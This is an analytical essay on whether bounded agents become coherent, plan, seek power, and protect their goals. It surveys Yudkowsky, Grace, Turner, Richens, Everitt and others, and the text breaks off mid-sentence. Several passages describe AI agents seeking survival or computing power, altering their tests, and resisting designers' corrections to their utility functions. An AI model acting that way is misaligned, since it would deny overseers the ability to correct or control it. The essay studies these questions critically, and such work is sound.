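A dealer can charge the foraging animal for a round trip through three sites because its detectors give it circular preferences. Coherence arguments give reason to expect that capable agents will lose such preferences, because the preferences waste resources. But removing an inconsistency takes time and memory, sometimes more than it saves. Both the waste and the resources needed to remove it affect whether the best program for a limited machine has consistent preferences over outcomes, property (a), and whether it is free of exploitable losses, property (e).

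### Why waste might lead to consistency

Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the argument, in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, starts from the link between inconsistent preferences and wasteful behaviour. The dean's offers to the scholar show that link for circular preferences, and the Allais paradox shows it for a less obvious inconsistency. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, and most also prefer a 9 per cent chance of $5 million to a 10 per cent chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with every prize ten times less likely, so no utility function fits both preferences.

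Suppose someone with both preferences holds the 10 per cent chance of $1 million and pays a penny to switch to the other gamble. Two ten-sided dice then decide the result, and she can win only if the first die shows a nine. If it does, she faces the first pair of gambles, so she pays another penny to switch back. She now holds the gamble she started with and is two cents poorer. She always pays the first penny and has a one in ten chance of paying the second, so she loses an average of 1.1 cents per round and gains nothing in return.

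Yudkowsky claims only that "sufficiently optimized" agents avoid such losses. He means agents from which some strong and general process has removed any behaviour that is clearly worse than an easily computed alternative. Training, programmers or the agent itself could do this. It can happen without anyone aiming at rationality, as long as someone notices the losses and changes the behaviour that caused them.

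In *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, Yudkowsky and Bagiński give two reasons to expect powerful agents to meet this condition. The practical ways of producing such agents tend to involve strong and general optimization, and the agents would probably go on to optimize themselves. But developers might make a powerful system by giving a fixed set of algorithms a lot of computing power and preventing the system from modifying itself or building other agents. Such a system could stay visibly inconsistent.

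According to Arbital, perfect coherence takes too much computation for any bounded agent. For example, an agent might give a low probability for a mathematical statement A, then a higher one for A together with B, a lemma that makes A easy to prove. Yet A and B together can never be more likely than A alone. Arbital's position is that humans will still be unable to predict any large inconsistency in advance, since the agent could have found and removed any that humans can find with little effort. Yudkowsky makes an exception for inconsistencies so harmless that removing them does not justify even a little computation.

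A weakness of this step is that an observer can take an afternoon to look for one inconsistency, while the agent has to act before its deadline without knowing which of its many decisions contains the problem. An observer can easily find the foraging animal's cycle, but the animal's brain can't remove it without settling for worse sites.

### Any behaviour maximizes some utility function

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that coherence arguments do not rule out any behaviour. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) explains the objection with the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. An observer can write down a utility function that equals 1 if the creature does what it in fact does in each situation, and 0 otherwise. The creature maximizes this function, so an agent can maximize expected utility without pursuing a goal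 in any ordinary sense.

The trick works because the observer may count a whole history as an outcome. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not wasted her money if she wanted to see Paris. Similarly, the foraging animal might want to visit its three sites in a circle. If outcomes are whole histories, property (a) holds for every agent. If only the final situation counts, both the circle and the trip to Paris are losses.

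Bounded optimality removes part of this difficulty because the designer's utility function defines what counts as a loss. If the designer scores the sites and subtracts the dealer's fees, the circle lowers the animal's score, whatever an observer says the animal wants. Property (e) then has a definite meaning. Property (a) still concerns the agent's own preferences, which we cannot infer from the designer's score.

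Grace replies to Shah that coherence arguments can make some behaviour less likely without making it impossible. She adds that an agent is coherent only if its behaviour fits the preferences it actually has, so an observer can't show that it is coherent by inventing a utility function that fits the behaviour. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there. The other wants to leave, but one partner wants to go to the mountains and the other to the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple is likely to drive off once they settle the argument.

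Her more realistic example is a software assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, and later a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes. If the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and to save money, it is failing by its own standards, and either the assistant or its developers have a reason to change it. One could also imagine an assistant that wanted exactly this sequence of deals, and it would not be failing by its own standards.

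Grace expects such changes to be modest. If an agent doesn't care whether it gives ten blue balls for a red one, or fifteen, or any number in between, it will more likely settle on twelve than start to want some elaborate sequence of trades. She also expects a more consistent agent to get more done, just as a car gets further when two people stop taking turns driving it towards different places. She concludes that coherence arguments describe a real force towards goal-directed behaviour, but that its strength is unknown. It has not been strong enough to stop humans from making the Allais choices.

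AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also by Grace, lists four conditions for this force to change an agent without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely loss must be large enough to deserve attention, the prospect of loss must move the agent towards consistency, and the agent must be able to alter its own preferences. A bounded agent needs time or memory to meet nearly all of these conditions. Grace's link between consistency and effectiveness also has exceptions, such as the foraging animal, which gets worse sites if it becomes consistent.

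### Training on long tasks

More recently, defenders of the coherence argument have appealed to the agent's training rather than its preferences. Developers now train many AI systems on long tasks and reward them for the result. A program that twitches or goes round in circles scores badly, even though its behaviour maximises some utility function. This answers Shah's objection for systems trained this way, because the reward, like the designer's utility function in Definition 6, comes from outside the agent.

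The answer also changes what the conclusion rests on. Whether training produces agents that care about results is an empirical question about developers and their methods, which no theorem about preferences settles. Coherence arguments only show how an agent should behave if it does care about results.

Inconsistency can do much more damage on longer tasks. Suppose an agent's conflicting preferences have a 1 per cent chance of ruining the whole task at each step. The agent completes 90 per cent of ten-step tasks but only 37 per cent of hundred-step tasks. A check that reduces the chance to 0.1 per cent raises these figures to 99 and 90 per cent. If a completed task earns one point per step, the check adds about 0.09 points per step on the short task and 0.54 on the long one. If running the check subtracts 0.2 points per step, the best program uses it only for the long task.

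These figures assume that the agent can't recover from a mistake. An agent that notices the mistake and goes back a few steps loses only some time, so the penalty grows more slowly with the length of the task. Training penalizes only inconsistencies that come up during training and lower the score, so an agent could learn to finish long programming projects without contradicting itself and still make the Allais choices when someone offers it gambles.

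### The price of a consistent answer

Russell and Subramanian's Theorem 2 provides a simple way to compare the losses from inconsistency with the losses from taking longer to think. If each second lowers a program's value by 0.01, a program with quality q that takes t seconds is worth q − 0.01t. Suppose a quick program sometimes contradicts itself, but takes only 2 seconds and has quality 0.80 with the losses from its contradictions included. A second program checks everything and is always consistent, with quality 0.85, but takes 10 seconds. The quick program is worth 0.78 and the consistent one 0.75, so the inconsistent program is better.

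On a machine k times as fast, the values are 0.80 − 0.02/k and 0.85 − 0.10/k. They are equal when k = 1.6, and above that speed the consistent program has the higher value. Coherence arguments become stronger here as hardware improves, provided that the task stays the same.

A dealer who exploits the agent's contradictions can make the consistent program the better choice, just as a faster machine can. The extra checking lowers the agent's payoff by 0.08 per decision, while the contradictions lower it by only 0.05. If dealers found the agent and raised the loss from contradictions above 0.08, the consistent program would do better even at the original speed.

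The designer might also find a program between the two. Suppose a one-second check catches the most common contradictions, which account for 0.04 of the 0.05 that the agent loses. The new program has quality 0.84 and takes 3 seconds.

| Program | Original speed | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, sometimes inconsistent | 0.780 | 0.790 | 0.798 |
| Quick, with a one-second check | **0.810** | **0.825** | 0.837 |
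| Fully consistent | 0.750 | 0.800 | **0.840** |

With this program available, full consistency is worth the extra computing time only if the machine is more than seven times as fast. The last few contradictions cause a loss of only 0.01, and removing them takes another seven seconds.

### When the agent has more beliefs to check

The speed at which consistency becomes worthwhile also depends on how the checking time grows as the agent learns more. Suppose the agent wants to know whether a set of statements, each linking several facts, can all be true together. It could try every combination of true and false for the facts, but each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. Cleverer methods are much faster on many problems, but in the worst case their running time also grows exponentially, as it does for inference in Horvitz's medical networks.

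In the example, the consistent program spends eight seconds more than the quick one. If that time doubles with each new belief and the loss from contradictions stays at 0.05, then after m new beliefs the consistent program wins only when

$$k > 1.6 \times 2^m$$

Ten new beliefs raise the required speed to about 1,600 times the original, and twenty raise it to about 1.7 million times. If the agent gains one belief each time its machine doubles in speed, the quick program stays ahead by 0.03 forever.

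This is close to a worst case, because most beliefs are unrelated. If 1,000 facts fall into 100 separate groups of ten, the agent can check each group by itself, which takes about 100,000 combinations, compared with about 10^301 for checking all the facts together. The agent misses nothing if the groups really are separate, but if a few weak links join them, it can be consistent within each group and still contradict itself between groups. For example, its assumptions about prices for one job may conflict with its assumptions for another.

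Preferences can be easier to keep consistent than beliefs. An agent that ranks 1,000 options by storing its choice for every pair needs 499,500 entries, and some of those choices may form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it instead stores one number for each option and picks the higher, it needs only 1,000 entries and cycles are impossible, so a limit on memory favours a utility function. The saving disappears if the agent has to work out each number with a long calculation every time, or if, like the foraging animal, it can sense only which option is better in some respect.

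### Better decisions that are less consistent

In *Accuracy and Coherence*, Thorstad argues that bounded agents often have to give up some consistency to make better decisions. He starts with the puzzle that humans are the most sophisticated thinkers on the planet, yet have at one time or another violated nearly every axiom of logic, probability theory and decision theory. Finding incoherence in a rat, by contrast, is noteworthy.

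His main example is a person buying a car. She could compare cars on the most important feature and use the next one only to break ties. If she first requires an automatic and then compares prices, she buys the cheapest automatic, even if a far safer one costs a few dollars more. Under a better rule, she ignores price differences under $1,000 and compares safety instead. But suppose she is choosing among three automatics. Car A costs $19,000 and has four safety stars, car B costs $18,600 and has two and a half, and car C costs $17,800 and has one. She prefers A to B and B to C for safety, but C to A because it is $1,200 cheaper. The better rule therefore produces circular preferences, which the simpler rule never does.

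A third rule would avoid the circle. If she values each star at $500 and subtracts the stars' value from the price, cars A, B and C come to $17,000, $17,350 and $17,300, so she ranks A first, C second and B last. A computer can apply this rule almost as quickly as the other two, so the best program would probably not contain this inconsistency. The example is more convincing for people, who find it hard to put a price on a safety star.

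Thorstad acknowledges that one example does not establish a general trade-off, but he identifies two causes that would make such trade-offs common. An agent with several strategies can choose one that suits the problem, but it may apply different strategies to two similar problems and reach conflicting answers. More complex thinking can also improve decisions while creating new ways to go wrong, such as reacting to the wording of a question. Both causes would help explain why the most sophisticated animals are also the least coherent. Part of the difference may also arise because experimenters can give humans many more kinds of problem than they can give rats, so they have more chances to catch a contradiction.

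If Thorstad is right about the causes, a system that gains a new method for some of its problems may make better decisions overall while contradicting itself more often. He also explains why the dispute matters more for bounded agents. Philosophers mostly agree that unlimited agents should be coherent and differ over the reason, but they disagree about whether bounded agents should be coherent at all when coherence makes them less accurate.

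### Coming closer to consistency

The philosopher Julia Staffel argues that thinkers who can't be perfectly coherent still benefit from coming closer to coherence. For example, suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5, which add up to 1.1. A bookmaker can charge the agent 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The agent spends $1.10 and gets $1 back whatever the weather, so it loses 10 cents. If it lowers both probabilities by 0.025, they add up to 1.05 and the sure loss falls to 5 cents.

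Its accuracy also improves. A standard measure adds up the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't, so lower scores are better.

| Probabilities (rain, no rain) | Sure loss | Error if it rains | Error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.5 | 10 cents | 0.41000 | 0.61000 |
| 0.575, 0.475 | 5 cents | 0.40625 | 0.60625 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0 | 0.40500 | 0.60500 |

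Going halfway halves the sure loss and removes three quarters of the avoidable error. A bounded agent that must spend resources on each further correction may therefore have good reason to stop before it is fully coherent. The direction of the correction also matters, because lowering only the probability of rain, to 0.55, would again leave a sure loss of 5 cents but would raise the error to 0.4525 if it rained.

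Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) and argue that rational agents need not comply with expected-utility theory. They point out that utility functions can't represent values that an agent can't measure on a common scale. They also note that the theory doesn't settle which preferences are acceptable, so even a perfectly consistent agent could have terrible ones.

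An agent whose values have no common scale has gaps in its preferences. For example, a woman may have no preference between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo, and $100 more or less may not change this. If she swaps the Lisbon job for the Oslo job, then swaps back to the Lisbon job at $100 less, she is worse off than when she started. She can prevent such losses, without ranking the jobs completely, by remembering what she has given up and refusing anything worse. But this rule takes memory, since the list of things she has given up grows with every swap. A program short of memory might do better to rank the two jobs arbitrarily and stick to the ranking.

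### Whether capability brings rationality with it

Consistency might also be a by-product of capability. *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (Krueger, 2019) uses that term for the idea that AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more capable, even if nobody designs them to. Krueger's example is a program that learns to classify images. Its test accuracy is usually below 100 per cent because some images are ambiguous. If the program's goal were accuracy and it could alter the test, it would replace the images with ones that all belong to a single class. In Krueger's experience, ordinary learning programs don't do this even when they could. A strong version of convergent rationality predicts that they would start to, given enough capacity and pressure to improve.

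Krueger suspects that this strong version is wrong. He compares a self-improving agent to someone who keeps adding 1 to a number and never reaches infinity. Each improvement may make the agent more rational without ever giving it a new kind of reasoning. He also regards rationality as partly a design choice, since developers can build a system that looks only one step ahead or give it a fixed and faulty model of its environment. Shah replied that convergent rationality holds only insofar as people build goal-directed agents. He thinks they probably will, because they want AI systems to achieve things for them.

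Under bounded optimality, whether the best program for the image classifier alters its test depends on the designer's score. If the score measures accuracy on the original images, altering the test gains nothing, so the best program leaves it alone however capable the machine is. If the designer chooses badly and the score is whatever number the test reports, the best program alters the test once the machine is capable enough to run a program that does so with little enough computation.

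The limits a designer builds into an agent can also be weaker than they look. A reader of Krueger's post cited OpenAI's account of simulated robots whose controllers had no memory. OpenAI believed that some of them stored information in the position of their arms. The forgetful driver could similarly get the one bit of memory he lacks by folding down his sun visor at the first junction. So a designer who relies on an agent being inconsistent because it lacks memory has to check what in its surroundings it could use to store information.

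*Contra "Strong Coherence"*, an essay from an online forum, argues that intelligent systems have many values rather than one fixed utility function that governs every choice. On this view, each value influences decisions in certain situations and grows stronger or weaker with experience. The essay's main evidence is that what animals want differs from what evolution favours, since mammals value play and friendship for their own sake. The essay calls for evidence that AI systems become more coherent as developers scale them up. Only measurements of trained networks can supply that evidence.

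One reader replied that such an agent will still remove conflicts between the values it cares about most. It may stop there, because turning itself into a maximizer of a single function would go against some of the values it already has. A bounded agent also has a computational reason to stop. Influences that apply only in certain situations take little computation, whereas using a single function for everything requires comparing each option with every other kind of good.

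Another reader pointed out an agent with changeable values could build a separate system that maximizes one function. The simplest design puts a mind inside a loop that scores its plans and keeps the best. He thought this would be inefficient at first and a bad idea for most goals, but possible for someone determined enough. The best program for the first agent's machine could therefore be inconsistent and still produce a more consistent successor on another machine.

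### Which inconsistencies are worth removing

All these cases involve the same comparison. Suppose an inconsistency affects a share p of the agent's decisions and loses an amount d each time. Checking for it takes t seconds per decision, and each second costs c. If the check always works, it improves the program when

$$p\,d > c\,t$$

The table applies this with c = 0.01.

| Share of decisions | Loss each time | Seconds to check | Average loss | Cost of checking | Best program |
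|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | removes it |
| 1 in 10 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.08 | keeps it |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | keeps it |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | removes it |

A bounded-optimal agent should therefore have few inconsistencies that are frequent, harmful and easy to detect. It should also lack rare ones that are disastrous enough. It may keep inconsistencies that seldom matter, that do little harm, or that it could find only by searching through a large number of beliefs. A faster machine makes checking faster, so fewer inconsistencies remain unless the agent's beliefs also multiply.

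Definition 6 counts only the program's running time, not the designer's work. If the designer can remove an inconsistency beforehand without making the program slower or increasing its memory use, the best program won't contain it, however small the loss it causes. The Allais choices are probably of this kind for an agent that already calculates with probabilities, since avoiding them would take a different formula but not a longer calculation. Removing inconsistencies takes real developers time and effort, so actual systems are likely to keep some that the best program would lack.

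The comparison also depends on the environments for which the designer chose the program. A dealer who discovers a rare inconsistency can make it come up in every trade, so the best program for a world with such dealers might include a defence. The defence could leave the preferences unchanged. For example, the foraging animal could refuse to pay to return to any site it has left that day. Starting at A, it would still pay to move to C and then to B, but not to return to A. It would lose two fees and end up at a slightly worse site, but the dealer could get nothing more. This rule limits the animal's losses even though its preferences still run in a circle, so small losses are weak evidence that an agent's choices fit a utility function.

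## Theorems on planning, subgoals and goal preservation in limited agents

An agent with circular preferences can still plan a route, stockpile fuel, or guard its own settings against tampering, so properties (b), (c) and (d) need separate arguments. Researchers have proved theorems that bear on each. Most of these theorems assume an agent that performs well, or whose choices respond to its goal in a certain way, and derive something about what it does or contains. They do not model the machine the agent runs on, so they apply to the best program for a limited machine only if that program meets their assumptions.

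### Why a table of answers does not fit

An agent that can look up the right action for every situation does not need to plan. Suppose an agent receives one of ten percepts at each step and chooses between two actions. A table of right actions needs one bit for each possible history of percepts, because the bit's position in the table can identify the history. There are 10⁷ histories of length 7 and 10⁸ of length 8. The 8-megabyte computer in Russell and Subramanian's chess example has 2²⁶ bits of memory, or about 67 million, so it can hold the table for length 7 but not for length 8.

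Each further step requires ten times as much memory, so a computer with a thousand times the memory could extend the table by only three steps. A program that acts well over long histories must therefore be much shorter than the table of its behaviour, so it has to exploit some pattern in the right answers.

However, a short program does not have to plan. The rule "take the left-hand action if the last percept was a 7" applies to histories of any length. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, gives the example of a program that always gets out of mazes without loops by following the left wall, without using a map or comparing routes.

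*Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a post written during a fellowship that Altair ran, turns the memory argument into a test an observer could apply. It calculates how far a table that stores every input with its output could be compressed. If all the entries differ, a table for m inputs has 2m entries and takes at least 2m log₂(2m) bits. For 1,000 inputs that is about 22,000 bits, so a shorter program that answers all 1,000 correctly can't be such a table. The bound doesn't apply to the ten-percept table, because it doesn't store its inputs, but that table still needs one bit per history.

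The post describes its result as a "very weak" selection theorem, meaning one that lets us infer a program's structure from its having passed some test. One reader objected that almost all real programs mix calculation with lookup. For example, a program might find the last digit of a number and then look up that digit's square in a list of ten. The author accepted that such mixtures exist, but replied that knowing a program's structure helps to predict what it will do with untested inputs.

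### Whether good behaviour requires a planner

*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) popularized the question of whether things that behave like agents must also be built like agents. Altair's working hypothesis is that an agent-like structure has three parts: a world model, a planning module that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their outcomes, and a representation of the agent's values, which is used to choose among those outcomes.

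Altair outlines a possible theorem. The first step is to run a large class of programs in a wide range of environments and discard any that perform badly or have descriptions that are too long. The length limit removes lookup tables, but it must leave room for at least one real agent, or no good program will survive. The next step is to run the remaining programs for longer and demand better performance. The hope is that the programs left will have more and more agent structure. Ideally, one could calculate the least agent structure a program must have from its length, running time and performance.

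Nobody has proved this. The web page *Agent structure problem* calls it a "pre-formal conjecture", and Altair says it isn't yet a conjecture because most of the terms still lack definitions. Programs with perfect performance and no agent structure might exist, and he would find a proof of that equally exciting.

Even if Altair's team found such a theorem, it might not apply to bounded-optimal programs. He limits the program's description length, which resembles a limit on memory, but he doesn't limit its speed. The program updates itself and acts once per step, however much computation that takes. Planners can be short but slow. A program that searches every line of play in chess takes little memory, so a length limit favours it over a store of good moves. A speed limit has the opposite effect. With two actions per step, a planner that looks 20 steps ahead must compare about a million sequences.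 If its machine can check 1,000 sequences per step, the planner takes about 1,000 steps to choose an action, while a stored rule gives one at once. The best program for a slow machine with plenty of memory might therefore do hardly any planning.

### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

A theorem from Google DeepMind does establish that sufficiently competent agents have something like one of Altair's three parts. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as an approximation of the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent always sees the current state, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the transition probabilities never change.

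The agent in the theorem takes a goal as an input and acts on it. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen, then the living room, then the charging station, and it can offer alternatives, such as fixing a machine or finding an engineer. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but it must satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

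$$P(\text{agent achieves the goal}) \ge (1-\delta)\, \max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ achieves the goal})$$

Here π ranges over all policies, and the bound must hold for every goal of depth n or less. If the best possible agent achieves some goal 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, an agent that meets the bound must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time.

The proof uses the agent's choices between goals. For example, a robot must try a door 100 times, and each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of opening it. The robot can aim for either at most r openings or more than r. When r is small, "more than r" is more likely to succeed. It is still slightly more likely at r = 29, but at r = 30 "at most r" becomes more likely. An optimal robot switches there, so someone who watched its choices could work out that the door opens about 30 per cent of the time. A robot that makes some mistakes may switch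 a little too early or too late, so its choices would give a range of possible values.

Theorem 1 gives the largest possible error in a probability P recovered in this way:

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with probability 0.5, goals of depth 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075. At depth 10,001 it is at most 0.0075. Longer goals can compensate for poor performance: an agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, reaches the same 0.075 bound at depth 901. But for a rare event with probability 0.01, the bound at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may behave as if the event never happens.

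The length of the goals is essential. Theorem 2 covers an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach with its next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. It would choose an action that works 60 per cent of the time just as it would one that works 90 per cent of the time, provided the alternatives are worse, so an observer can learn nothing about the individual probabilities from its choices. Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter, with its one-action episodes, resembles this agent.

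### Whether the best program meets the regret bound

The regret bound compares the agent with the best possible policy, and a bounded-optimal program can fall far short of that policy, as the three-rule machine does. A full model may also be too big for the machine's memory. A world with 10,000 states and ten actions has a billion transition probabilities, which would not fit on a machine with 2²⁶ bits even at one bit each. If the world has no pattern that lets a program compress them, no program on that machine can satisfy a tight regret bound at great depth.

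The theorem becomes relevant if the designer scores the agent on many long goals and the machine can run a program that scores well. Suppose the score is the agent's success rate as a fraction of the best possible rate, averaged over the goals. If some program on the machine averages 0.9, the bounded-optimal program averages at least 0.9. This is still weaker than what Theorem 1 requires, because a program with a high average can fail completely at a few goals.

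Richens and colleagues tested such uneven agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. That error fell roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the goal depth, so quadrupling the depth about halved it. This is some evidence for the link between average scores and world models, though the environment was tiny and fully visible to the agent.

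Property (b) requires more than a recoverable model. Someone could reconstruct a city map from the turns a driver makes between every pair of addresses, even if the driver was following a printed list of turns for each trip. The theorem covers such a driver because its method uses only behaviour. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A list for every pair of addresses soon outgrows a small memory, so a limited driver has to store the information more compactly. A map with a route-finding procedure is one way to do that, but nobody has shown that it is always the best way when both time and memory are limited.

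The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at many long goals, which is most of property (b), so it can't show that the best program will have that competence. That depends on whether the designer's tasks reward it and whether the machine can support it. The goals in the theorem also come from outside the agent, like instructions, so an agent could pursue each one skilfully and have no lasting goal of its own.

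### Counting the goals that favour survival

Property (c) concerns things that help with nearly any final goal, such as staying in operation. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in fully observable environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that stays alive or keeps options open. That result covers only optimal policies, which a limited machine may be unable to run. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed this restriction.

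Their introductory example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest utility in two of the six possible orders and a fruit in the other four, so a utility maximizer would survive under twice as many orders as it would die under. With 99 fruits instead of two, the ratio would be 99 to 1.

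The count can favour survival even when the agent doesn't choose optimally. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two times in three. One that takes a number from 1 to 6 and goes to the ghost only on a 1 survives for five of the six numbers. Turner and Tadepalli call such rules retargetable, which means roughly that any setting that makes the agent choose death can be rearranged so that it chooses survival. Theorem 3.6 states that if n different rearrangements always work and never produce the same setting twice, settings favouring survival outnumber those favouring death by at least n to 1. The theorem doesn't apply to a "stubborn" rule that always goes to the ghost, since no change of setting affects it.

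Retargetability is a property of the process that produces an agent, not of the finished agent. For bounded optimality, that process is the designer's search for the best program, and the adjustable setting is her utility function U. The theorem applies if changing U changes the best program's behavior in the right way. Whether it does depends on how much computation the different outcomes require.

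Suppose Pac-Man needs no thought to run into the ghost, but steering through the maze to either fruit takes so much computation that the delay lowers the score by 6. The best program then changes for two of the six utility functions.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome if thinking is free | Best outcome if reaching fruit costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost | ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost | ghost |
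| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | ghost (5 against 4) |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | ghost (5 against 4) |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | apple |

The count is now four to two against survival, instead of four to two in favour. The search for the best program is no longer retargetable from death to survival, because swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry doesn't always swap the choice. On a machine more than 1.2 times as fast, the delay lowers utility by less than 5 and the original count returns. Turner and Tadepalli's result therefore carries over to bounded-optimal programs when the machine can reach the larger set of outcomes with about as little computation as the smaller one. Staying in operation often takes no extra computation, so it may well meet this condition, but acquiring power over other people would usually take much more.

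The random rule also shows that the theorem does not establish property (c). An agent that picks outcomes at random usually survives, but not because survival helps with anything. The theorem is a count of settings and does not describe the agent's reasons. The same kind of count applies to choices unrelated to power. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first actions, including moving down and moving left. For an agent that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, settings that favour one of the other four actions outnumber by four to one those that favour moving down, and the same is true of moving left.

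### How strong a tendency the risk argument needs

The most serious published objection comes from Thorstad (2026). In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI depends on a strong version of the claim that most goals share instrumental subgoals. He examines the leading defences of this claim, including the power-seeking theorems, and concludes that none establishes a strong enough version. Among the theorems, he focuses on the 2021 model by Turner and colleagues. His earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), had already argued that such theorems face five challenges.

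Pac-Man avoids the ghost under most utility functions, but this is a much weaker tendency than disempowering everyone who might interfere with him. The count also gives all six utility functions equal weight, while developers choose goals for a purpose and test the results. The 2022 result drops the assumption of optimality, which extends the theorem to more agents but doesn't strengthen its conclusion, so Thorstad's objection seems to apply to it as well.

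Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks the claim may have limited use for prediction, because we can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. For example, a locksmith's tools and a pilot's licence each open up possibilities that the other doesn't. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. That chance depends on how an agent compares with its rivals, so a program far from perfect rationality might still have a good chance.

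Bounded agents also have a reason to want more computing power, which perfectly rational agents don't need for their own thinking. In the three-rule example, doubling the machine's speed raises the best score from 0.25 to 0.455 per episode. Suppose the agent could give up one episode to double its speed permanently, which the original set-up doesn't allow. It would lose 0.25 once and gain about 0.2 in every later episode, putting it ahead after two. If upgrades like this are available in the designer's environments, the best program will probably acquire them. But it could do so simply because its first instruction is "upgrade", with no representation of what the extra speed is for. Such a program would not look for other sources of computing power if that upgrade were unavailable.

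### When a perfectly rational agent keeps its goal

Omohundro argued informally that a self-modifying system will protect its utility function. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) made part of this argument precise. In Hibbard's model, an agent modifies itself only if the change strictly increases expected utility, and an optimal agent never chooses to change its utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proved a stronger result and identified designs for which the argument fails.

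They consider an AI system that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. Because of a bug in the interface, the system can send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future.

A *hedonistic* agent judges future events by the utility function it will have at the time. It sends the command because its future self will be perfectly satisfied whatever happens on the board (Theorem 14). An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but assumes it will keep acting as it does now, even if it modifies itself. It is indifferent to the command and might send it by accident (Theorem 15). A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts that its modified self would act differently. It expects that a self satisfied with any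 result would play worse chess, so it keeps its goal.

Theorem 16 generalizes the last case. Suppose a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, and neither its beliefs nor its utility function depends directly on which modifications it makes. Then every policy it later switches to does exactly as well, by the original utility function, as the original policy would have. Everitt and colleagues' proof covers agents that break ties arbitrarily, so it doesn't need Hibbard's requirement of strict improvement. The theorem applies only to situations the agent reaches, so a later policy may behave badly in situations that never arise. It also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chessboard program so that it reports wins.

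This is property (d), and it is a problem for designers who give an agent the wrong utility function. Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist the designers' attempts to correct it.

Everitt and colleagues justify studying perfect rationality partly by saying that it "may be viewed as a limit point for increasing intelligence". If bounded optimality is the limit instead, their assumptions are harder to satisfy. The starting policy must be the best of all policies, including those that no program on the machine can produce. Their model also assumes that thinking takes no time, so keeping and consulting a goal uses no resources.

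Working out every decision from a goal may take a real machine a long time. Suppose an agent that does this takes 4 seconds per decision and is always right, while a stored rule takes 1 second and is right 95 per cent of the time. If a right decision is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and each second of delay subtracts 0.05, then consulting the goal is worth 0.80 and using the rule is worth 0.90. Judged by its present goal, the agent does better if it replaces the goal with the rule. On a machine five times as fast, the values are 0.96 and 0.94, so the agent should keep the goal. On either machine, the rule can't adapt if circumstances change.

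A limited agent might also do best with an ignorant design, because predicting the effects of self-modification uses memory and time, which are wasted if the agent can almost never modify itself. If bugs like the one in the chess interface are common, the best program avoids them, but a fixed instruction never to send certain commands may be enough. Such a program would keep its behaviour intact without any general tendency to defend its goal.

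### Small errors that grow

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) drops the assumption of perfect choice from Everitt and colleagues' model. Its agent is an ε-optimizer, meaning its expected future utility is at most ε below the best possible. The agent receives utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts future utility by a factor of γ per step. With γ = 0.9, its total expected discounted utility is at most 10.

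Theorem 7 states that by step t, a self-modifying agent that began as an ε-optimizer may have changed into one that loses as much as

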